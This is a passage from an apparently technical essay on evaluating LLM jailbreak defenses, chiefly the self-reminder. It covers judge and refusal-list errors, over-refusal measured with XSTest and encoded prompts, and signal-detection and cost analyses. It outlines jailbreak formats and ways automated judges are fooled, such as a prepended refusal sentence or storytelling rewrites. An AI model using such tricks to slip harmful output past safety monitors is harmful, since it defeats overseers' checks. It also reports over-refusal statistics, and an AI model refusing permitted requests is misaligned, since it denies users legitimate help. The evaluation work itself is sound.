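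Whether a phrase list overcounts or undercounts refusals depends on the list. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, the HarmBench phrases missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly ones with indirect wording, and wrongly flagged only about 4 of the 106 compliant answers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used patterns that also cover ethics disclaimers and misuse warnings. These patterns agreed with human labels on 80% of 200 responses and counted more refusals than people did. A list that includes such patterns seems more likely to mistake the cautious phrases prompted by a reminder for a refusal.

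Word lists can also miss a defense's real benefit. Some jailbreaks tell the model to give two replies, one normal and one unrestricted. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, undefended ChatGPT apologized in the first reply and wrote an advertisement for illegal drugs in the second. With the reminder, it only refused. A search for refusal phrases would count the attack as failed in both cases and show no benefit from the reminder.

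Language-model judges can make similar mistakes. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defense against weight edits that remove a model's refusals, describes a judge that labeled a step-by-step guide to stealing a neighbor's decorations as a refusal, apparently because the guide included a note about consequences and local laws. In the same paper, a word list and a language-model judge agreed on 88% of a sample of prompts for one defended model and 65% for another, so at least one of the methods must work differently depending on the defense.

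Gao measured the effect of a polite opening by adding one sentence of refusal before harmful responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The sentence reversed 39% of Phi-3.5-mini's verdicts, 83% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 88% of Qwen2.5-3B's, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. The figure for Qwen2.5-3B is based on only 16 responses. Presenting the text as educational reversed fewer of the three general-purpose models' verdicts, but still between 31% and 81%. Two people then read 80 of the responses with reversed verdicts, and all 80 still contained the harmful content. In two cases, the opening refusal had also misled one of the readers.

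If a reminder made the model begin every harmful answer with such a sentence, Phi-3.5-mini's TPR would fall from about 65% to 40%. At a true success rate of 50%, the ASR it measures would fall from 39% to 26%. Few reminders would affect every harmful answer this way, so this is close to a worst case for that judge. The ASR measured by the HarmBench classifier would hardly change.

The classifier has a different weakness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 harmful and 50 safe responses in other styles. A person relabeled the new versions without seeing the original labels and, for the storytelling style, agreed with every one. The table shows how many responses each judge would flag as harmful, calculated from its published error rates.

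| Judge | Original responses | Same responses as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 58 |

The HarmBench classifier's count falls by 16 although both columns contain 50 harmful responses. Its TPR drops from 88% to 64%, close to the change in the invented example. Llama Guard's count rises slightly, so it would understate the benefit of a defense that changed style this way. A reminder can easily keep a role-play jailbreak from turning answers into stories, but it doesn't usually cause that change itself. If it prevents the stories, the HarmBench classifier may catch a larger share of the remaining successes than it did before.

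#### When the direction is still safe

Researchers who rely on one automatic judge can argue that such errors are too small to explain a large effect. If the defense had no real effect on ChatGPT, a judge that caught every successful jailbreak without the defense would have to miss 71% of them with it to produce the fall from 67% to 19%. The HarmBench classifier's loss in the storytelling test was much smaller.

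Researchers can also score the same responses with several judges. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) did this for a defense of models that accept images. The four judges gave success rates that differed by a factor of two to four, mainly because they scored partly completed code differently, but the effect was significant and in the same direction under all four. This is good evidence that the direction didn't depend on one judge's peculiarities, but weaker evidence against an error that all the judges share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were nearly unanimous about some harmful behaviors and still disagreed with the human labels.

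These replies work for drops of 40 or 50 percentage points, but they don't help much with a drop of 10 points or a comparison of two good defenses that leave success rates of 6% and 8%.

### The marker in the self-reminder study

The self-reminder study is a useful case because Xie and colleagues hand-labeled 200 ChatGPT responses in each arm. To save labor in the full test, they added a request to each malicious instruction that the answer begin with a marker such as "YES". The first automatic check counted the attack as successful if the marker appeared. The second asked ChatGPT itself whether the response contained the harmful material. A person decided the roughly 10% of cases in which the checks disagreed.

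| Accuracy against human labels | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 91.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT classifier | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Both, when they agreed | 98.3% | 98.9% |

With the reminder, the marker check became more accurate and the classifier less accurate. Accuracy also changes with the mix of successes and failures, so the table doesn't show whether the reminder changed their error rates. At the study's own success rates, a marker check with a TPR of 88% and an FPR of 1.5% in both arms would produce the reported accuracies, as would a classifier with a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 9% in both arms. Publishing the two error rates for each arm would have shown whether they changed.

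The combined method's errors hardly affect the main result. The two checks agreed on the wrong answer for 3 of the 200 responses without the reminder and 2 of the 200 with it. If all five errors favored the reminder, they would account for about 2.5 of the 48 percentage points in the measured reduction, assuming people settled the remaining cases correctly. The true error rates could be somewhat higher, since 200 responses is a small sample, but they could not plausibly explain most of the reduction.

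The marker may have had a larger effect by changing the attack itself. Xie and colleagues ran a sample of the data with and without it:

| | Undefended ASR | ASR with reminder | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without marker | 65.74% | 22.04% | 43.7 | 66% |
| With marker | 68.89% | 19.63% | 49.3 | 72% |

The marker, a request to begin with "YES", raised the undefended ASR and lowered the defended one, making the reduction 5.6 points larger. Chouldechova and colleagues mention an instruction to start with an agreeable phrase as an example of a jailbreak, which might explain the rise in the undefended arm. The request may also have helped a model that had just been told to be responsible recognize the attack, but nobody has tested this.

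Xie and colleagues call the marker's impact "not significant" and say that it wouldn't affect their analysis. That is fair with respect to the reminder's basic benefit. The four percentages match whole numbers of responses out of 540. With samples of that size, the extra 5.6 points would have a standard error of nearly 4 if the responses were independent, so chance could easily explain the difference. But the data are also consistent with an effect of 10 points. The headline reduction of 47.87 points comes from inputs with the marker, which ordinary users don't add, so 44 points may be the better estimate for them.

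### Validating the judge in each arm

To rule out unequal errors, a tester needs human labels from both arms. She should mix the responses, hide which arm each came from, and have at least two people label them by a written criterion. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) did this for a defense that changes a model's internal processing. The raters, who did not know the model or condition, judged one attack successful in all 20 undefended responses and none of the 18 defended ones. The gain was, if anything, larger than the one measured with the automatic judge. Hiding the arm is harder when the defense is a reminder, because a sentence about responsible AI in the response may reveal it.

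A judge's TPR can be measured only on successful attacks, which are scarce in the defended arm. If 20% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 200 responses contains about 40 successes, and an estimated TPR of 90% would be uncertain by about 9 points either way. Reducing this uncertainty to 5 points takes about 140 successes, or about 700 labeled responses. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against which attacks rarely succeeded, and checked a random 100 responses from each. Such a sample can show whether a judge labels failed attacks as successes, but it provides little evidence of whether the judge misses real successes.

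An evaluator can label fewer responses by sampling separately from those the judge flags and those it doesn't, as long as she weights the results by the size of each group. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 1,000 defended responses. She reads 100 of the flagged ones and finds 90 true successes, then reads 100 of the other 800 and finds 5. The estimated total is 180 + 40 = 220 successes, which gives a success rate of 22% and a true positive rate for the judge of 180 / 220, or 82%. Without the weights, she would calculate the true positive rate as 90 / 95, or 95%. Luo and Han drew 25 flagged and 25 unflagged responses from each experiment, and a judge's accuracy on such a balanced sample can differ from its accuracy on all responses.

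Labels are less useful when many of the labeled answers have the same text. In *The Price of Safety*, an annotator who didn't know the condition labeled 108 answers, of which only 23 were distinct. A defended model that always refuses in the same words would cause the same problem. The labeled sample should also cover the different topics and attacks. The automatic evaluation in *AI Security Leaderboard* missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. If a reminder stopped mainly the cybersecurity attacks, a larger share of the remaining jailbreaks would be in biology, where the judge misses more of them.

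Labeling only one arm and applying its error rates to both can be worse than no correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this by comparing two models' answers to biology exam questions, which has the same structure as comparing two arms. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Separate error rates gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points because the judge's J on Gemma's answers was only 0.09.

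Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model, and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. An interval for the difference that includes zero isn't enough to justify shared error rates, since a small sample will nearly always produce one. Fiedler also favors a different estimator, PPI++, which starts from the human-labeled success rate in each arm and adjusts it by

$$\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all responses}-\text{judge's rate on the labeled ones}).$$

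The weight $\lambda$ shrinks toward zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies more on the human labels instead of magnifying the judge's errors. This method was the most reliable in Fiedler's tests, though it overstated Gemma's lead in biology, which it estimated at about 14 points.

For many tests of reminders, the simplest solution is to read every response instead of correcting for the judge's errors. Mia and colleagues' nine attacks produced 450 final responses per arm, fewer than would be needed to estimate the judge's true positive rate precisely at a 20% success rate.

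## Leaving out benign requests

A chatbot that refuses every message and one with a perfect defense would both have an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, even on a flawless test of harmful requests.

Two of the sixteen defenses that Mia and colleagues compared, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, made both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B refuse all 450 XSTest prompts, of which 200 are harmful and 250 are harmless. The ASR on the harmful prompts was therefore 0%, and overall accuracy was 44.4%, the share of XSTest prompts that are harmful. An over-refusal rate of exactly 100% may come from a fault in the setup rather than in the methods, but the ASR would be 0% in either case.

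Robust Aligned refused every harmless question and still had a slightly higher average attack success rate than the self-reminder (6.67% versus 6.44%) across the nine jailbreak attacks on Llama.

*DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar case on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B. SmoothLLM, which randomly perturbs the user's input, cut the average ASR from 23.7% to 0.4% but refused about 96% of harmless requests. Someone who saw only the ASRs would conclude that it works extremely well on this model. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, SmoothLLM refused only 10% of harmless prompts and left an average ASR of 20% on Llama. The two teams used different models and attacks, and probably also set up SmoothLLM differently.

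### The reminder's cost on two models

The self-reminder raised Llama's refusal rate on the 250 harmless prompts from 8.0% to 22.0% (35 more refusals), but raised Qwen's only from 2.4% to 4.8% (6 more). The table shows the over-refusal rates that Mia and colleagues found for the four prompt-based defenses.

| Defense | Over-refusal, Llama | Over-refusal, Qwen | Average jailbreak ASR, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
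| None | 8.0% | 2.4% | 34.00% |
| Reminder | 22.0% | 4.8% | 6.44% |
| Refusal examples | 7.2% | 7.6% | 20.22% |
| Safety ranked above helpfulness | 17.6% | 7.2% | 6.22% |
| Intention analysis | 32.4% | 23.2% | 4.22% |

A defense's effect on over-refusal in one model does not reliably predict its effect in another. Refusal examples slightly reduced over-refusal on Llama but tripled it on Qwen. The reminder and the prompt that ranks safety above helpfulness have almost the same ASR on Llama, so over-refusal could be used to choose between them. By that measure, the ranking prompt is better for Llama, but the reminder refused fewer harmless prompts on Qwen.

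The same study also scored answers to the harmless prompts for relevance, quality and helpfulness, and averaged the three into a utility score. On Qwen, the reminder raised this score from 76.35% to 81.62%, so a deployer might gain more from better answers than she loses from six extra refusals.

On Llama, the utility score fell only from 76.00% to 75.27%, and its helpfulness part even rose slightly, despite the 35 extra refusals. This may be because the over-refusal rate includes partial refusals, in which the model objects but still gives some help. Better answers to the other prompts could also have made up for the refusals. In either case, anyone looking only at the utility score would have missed a large rise in over-refusal.

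### Standard tasks

To check how a defense affects harmless use, testers can run general ability tests, such as translation or math, or send benign requests that resemble harmful ones in wording or topic. They can also put harmless requests into the same format as the attacks. A defense can do well on one of these checks and badly on another.

Xie and colleagues relied mainly on general ability tests. They gave ChatGPT twelve standard language tasks with and without the self-reminder, including summarizing news, translating from English to German and judging the sentiment of film reviews. Ten of the scores changed by less than two points. The score for recognizing paraphrases rose from 79.88 to 82.64. Accuracy at deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither fell from 72.90% to 69.03%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the reminder made ChatGPT more careful and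 so more likely to choose the neutral option.

These results are good evidence that the reminder doesn't damage ChatGPT's general abilities, but they provide little evidence about over-refusal, because a film review or a news article rarely contains anything to refuse. The instructions for the eight language-understanding tasks also asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which left little room for comments about responsible AI. Zeng and colleagues' check of the forewarning with MT-bench, the test of general helpfulness, has the same basic weakness.

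The supplement to the self-reminder study has only three borderline but harmless examples, about buying a gun in California, buying marijuana and finding a surrogate mother. ChatGPT answered all three with the reminder, but the surrogacy answer became less useful. Without the reminder, ChatGPT suggested clinics, agencies, matching websites, personal referrals and a lawyer. With it, ChatGPT suggested only a healthcare provider or an agency, and devoted most of the answer to legal, emotional and financial warnings. This loss wouldn't show up in a count of refusals. But three hand-picked examples can't show how often it happens, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover every type of user query.

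### Harmless requests that look dangerous

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk et al., 2023) is designed to find models that react to alarming words instead of to what the user wants. It has 25 harmless questions for each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and historical events. It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by slightly editing the harmless ones, so that killing a Python process, for example, becomes killing a person. A model that refuses every prompt containing "kill" will do well on the harmful prompts and badly on the harmless ones.

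In an early test on Mistral 7B, a safety system prompt reduced unsafe answers but raised the share of harmless questions that the model refused, fully or partially, from 1.6% to 18.8%. With the safety prompt, the model refused 48% of questions about the private details of fictional characters and 36% of questions about violence in safe contexts such as games, but none of the questions about definitions or historical events. The same prompt could therefore affect a gaming help desk much more than a history tutor.

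Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety training, where models learn to associate harmless cues with refusal. It notes that even when general harmless examples are added to the training data, models can still severely over-refuse harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. General examples may be just as inadequate for testing whether a reminder causes over-refusal.

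*Beyond the Prompt* (November 2026) shows how misleading standard tasks can be. It tested the self-reminder on three diffusion language models, using 180 prompts from each of several test sets. The standard tasks in the table are science questions, math problems and programming exercises.

| Model | Average ASR: none → reminder | Standard tasks refused: none → reminder | Harmless XSTest prompts refused: none → reminder |
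|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 63.29% → 28.41% | 0.00% → 0.93% | 12.22% → 20.56% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 61.05% → 26.62% | 0.00% → 0.56% | 10.00% → 20.56% |
| Dream-7B | 44.27% → 13.86% | 1.11% → 2.62% | 28.33% → 27.49% |

On both LLaDA models, the reminder raised the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts by 8 to 11 percentage points. A tester who used only the standard tasks would have found almost no over-refusal from the reminder. On Dream-7B, which already refused more than a quarter of the harmless XSTest prompts without a defense, the reminder didn't increase that share.

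Yin and colleagues found the reverse pattern on Qwen2.5-72B. The model refused 5.6% of 805 everyday instructions from the AlpacaEval set with the self-reminder, compared with 0.1% without it. With or without the reminder, it refused none of 775 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts made with the method of OR-Bench, another over-refusal test, so these prompts may have been too easy for it. A tester who used only the suspicious-looking prompts would have missed about 44 extra refusals of everyday instructions.

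An optimized version of the reminder led to refusals of only 2.1% of the everyday instructions and had a lower average ASR than the original, 9.7% compared with 11.4%. Better wording can therefore reduce both ASR and refusals of benign requests.

Over-refusal rates from different studies aren't directly comparable, because researchers define refusal differently. Yin and colleagues don't count a cautious answer as a refusal if it still gives useful information, while Mia and colleagues count partial refusals. Most tests use single questions, but a reminder might have a different effect in a conversation with several turns. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends XSTest to twelve types of prompt and adds a benchmark of such conversations.

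### Harmless requests in the attack's format

XSTest's harmless prompts are plain questions, while the attacks in a jailbreak test are usually role-plays, ciphers or other elaborate constructions. A defense that makes the model refuse everything in a cipher would lower the ASR of a cipher attack to zero without affecting the XSTest result. A tester has to send harmless requests in the cipher too to detect this.

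In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same themes from JailbreakBench, and sent each in plain text and in encoded form. To encode a request, they replaced letters with similar-looking characters and put the result in a template that told the model about the encoding. The table shows how often each model refused.

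| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models refused at least 91% of the encoded harmful requests, so a test without harmless requests would make them look almost equally safe, with Llama slightly ahead. But Llama refused encoded harmless requests just as often. Its harm gap, the paper's term for the difference between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, fell from 82 percentage points in plain text to zero with encoding, while Qwen's was still 61 points.

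The researchers then used the same template but left the requests readable. Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests in this form, so the template alone caused most of its over-refusal. Qwen refused only 12%, which means its over-refusal came mainly from the disguised characters.

Testing only harmful requests can also hide an improvement. Tülu-3's developers published versions of the model from successive stages of training. Between the first and last stages, refusals of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which looks like a slight decline in safety. But refusals of encoded harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap grew from 20 to 46 points.

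These results come from small models and mostly from one encoding. With a second encoding, Llama kept a harm gap of 18 points, so it could still distinguish the requests to some extent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested no defenses, but their method would work equally well for testing a reminder. In the nine-attack comparison, the reminder cut the ASR of the Cipher attack on Llama from 40% to 0%. The reminder may have helped Llama recognize the harmful requests, or made it refuse anything in a cipher. Mia and colleagues measured over-refusal only on plain prompts, so we can't tell from their results which happened.

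A reminder that makes the model refuse every message written in cipher may do little harm in practice, because few people have an innocent reason to use ciphers with a chatbot. But many ordinary users ask for role-play, fiction and programming help, which jailbreaks also often use, and refusing all of these requests would make the model much less useful.

### Better discrimination or more caution

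A reminder can lower the ASR by helping the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or just by making it refuse more readily. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects. Suppose the model gives every request a danger score and refuses if the score is above a threshold. Harmful requests tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. As *Sensitivity or Criterion* (2026) explains, the sensitivity $d'$ is the distance between the centers of the two groups, measured in units of their spread, and the criterion $c$ is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those centers.

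Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread,

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big],$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means that it refuses more readily. If a reminder only lowers the threshold, both refusal rates rise and $d'$ stays the same.

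The next table applies these formulas to the results from Mia and colleagues for Llama, treating every failed attack as a refusal.

| Defense | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 8.0% | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Reminder | 93.6% | 22.0% | 2.3 | −0.4 |
| Refusal examples | 79.8% | 7.2% | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| Safety ranked above helpfulness | 93.8% | 17.6% | 2.5 | −0.3 |
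| Intention analysis | 95.8% | 32.4% | 2.2 | −0.6 |

With the reminder, $d'$ rises from about 1.8 to 2.3 and $c$ falls from about 0.5 to −0.4, so the model became both better at distinguishing attacks from harmless prompts and more inclined to refuse. If only the threshold had moved, a model that refused 22% of the harmless prompts would have refused about 85% of the attacks. Greater caution alone could therefore explain about 19 points of the 28-percentage-point drop in ASR.

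The reminder and the refusal examples have nearly the same $d'$, although their ASRs are 6% and 20%. By this measure, the reminder stops more attacks because it makes Llama more cautious, not better at recognizing harm.

These figures are only an illustration, because the attacks are AdvBench requests inside jailbreaks, while the harmless prompts are plain XSTest questions. A reminder that helped Llama detect the format of a jailbreak would raise $d'$ even if Llama were no better at detecting harmful requests.

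XSTest's own harmful prompts are edited versions of its harmless ones, so they allow a closer comparison. On these plain prompts, the reminder lowered Llama's $d'$ from about 3.4 to 2.8 and its $c$ from −0.3 to −0.6. Llama gave a harmful answer to only about five of the harmful prompts without the reminder and four with it, so chance could explain the fall in $d'$. Qwen's $d'$ changed little, from about 3.8 to 4.0, while its $c$ fell from 0.1 to −0.3. The reminder clearly made both models more cautious here, but it did not clearly improve their discrimination.

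Gupta and Tanwisuth used the same analysis to measure how far system prompts shifted models toward refusing. The average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing unsafe requests and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering directly. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, lowering $c$ from 0.55 to 0.30 would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. The prompts' effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent.

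They also varied how specific the prompts were. The average $c$ was 0.51 with vague prompts and 0.36 with prompts that gave explicit rules and a default action for uncertain cases, while $d'$ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. More detailed instructions thus made the models refuse more without reliably improving their judgment.

In this study, an 8-billion-parameter model classified the responses, and its final labels agreed with one human rater on only 69% of a sample of 105. The three strongest models answered just 28 to 30 requests per prompt. The study also used plain requests, so a reminder could still help models tell harmful requests from benign ones when a jailbreak hides the harm.

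Earlier work on models' internal states suggests the same thing. In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) wrote pairs of harmful and harmless "how to" questions that share a verb, such as disposing of evidence and disposing of recycling. In the eight small models they examined, the internal states for harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt. Adding a safety prompt didn't noticeably increase the separation, but it moved the states for both kinds of question in a direction associated with refusal.

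The effect of a safety prompt depended on how each model behaved without it. Llama 2's official safety prompt cut Orca-2's rate of harmful compliance from 54% to 2%, while raising its refusals of harmless questions only from 0% to 4%. Llama 2 itself already refused all the harmful questions, so the prompt only increased its refusals of harmless ones, from 4% to 21%. Zheng and colleagues had removed pairs in which GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, so a test with more ambiguous harmless questions might have produced more refusals.

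Signal detection also shows why standard tasks can miss over-refusal. Suppose everyday tasks have danger scores two standard deviations below those of harmless XSTest prompts. A threshold change that raises XSTest refusals from 8% to 22% would raise refusals of everyday tasks from 0.03% to only 0.28%. With the reminder, a test of 180 everyday tasks would produce an average of about 0.5 refusals.

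### How much of the traffic is harmful

Whether the reminder is worth using also depends on how many messages are attacks. Suppose a deployer receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 500 are harmless but safety-adjacent. Assume that, as on Llama, the reminder lowers the success rate of jailbreaks from 34.00% to 6.44% and raises refusals of the safety-adjacent messages from 8% to 22%. Assume also that it has no effect on the other harmless messages.

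| Jailbreaks per 10,000 messages | Harmful answers prevented | Extra refusals | Extra refusals per harmful answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 70 | 25 |
| 100 | 28 | 70 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 276 | 70 | 0.25 |

With 100 jailbreaks a day, the reminder is worthwhile if a harmful answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as an unnecessary refusal. With ten a day, it is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 25 times as bad. The published ASR and over-refusal rates are the same in every row.

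The best threshold changes in the same way. Let $N_h$ and $N_b$ be the numbers of harmful and safety-adjacent harmless messages, and let $C_h$ and $C_b$ be the costs of one harmful answer and one unnecessary refusal. In the signal detection model, the threshold with the lowest total cost is

$$c^*=\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{N_b\,C_b}{N_h\,C_h}.$$

At a $d'$ of 2.3, a tenfold drop in the number of jailbreaks raises the best $c$ by 1.0. The reminder lowered $c$ on Llama by slightly less, 0.9, so a threshold that is right for a heavily attacked service could be much too strict for one that is rarely attacked.

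The assumption that the reminder doesn't affect everyday messages matters a great deal. The row with 100 jailbreaks has 9,400 such messages. If refusals of these rose by 5.5 percentage points, as in the AlpacaEval test on Qwen2.5-72B, the deployer would turn away another 517 harmless messages a day, over seven times the 70 in the table. A small rise in refusals of everyday requests can therefore block more harmless messages than a large rise in refusals of requests like those in XSTest.

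### When a high refusal rate is acceptable

Some deployers can reasonably tolerate a lot of over-refusal. A bank loses little if its customer service chatbot won't discuss weapons in video games, and the customer can easily ask elsewhere. A company might also add a strict reminder only for accounts with a history of attempted jailbreaks, where harmful requests make up a much larger share of the messages. If one harmful answer could contribute to mass casualties, a deployer may accept thousands of unnecessary refusals to prevent it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all encoded text.

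The same refusal rate could be unacceptable in a chatbot for nurses or computer security staff. Questions about overdoses or malware are routine for them, and a refusal could delay treatment or leave a system exposed. The deployer of such a chatbot would learn more from a sample of its users' harmless questions than from XSTest, whose questions about fictional characters and video games have little to do with the service.

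A deployer who can tolerate many refusals still needs to know how many to expect and which users they affect. If unnecessary refusals did her no harm, she wouldn't need a reminder, because a chatbot that always gives the same refusal would be safer and cheaper to run.
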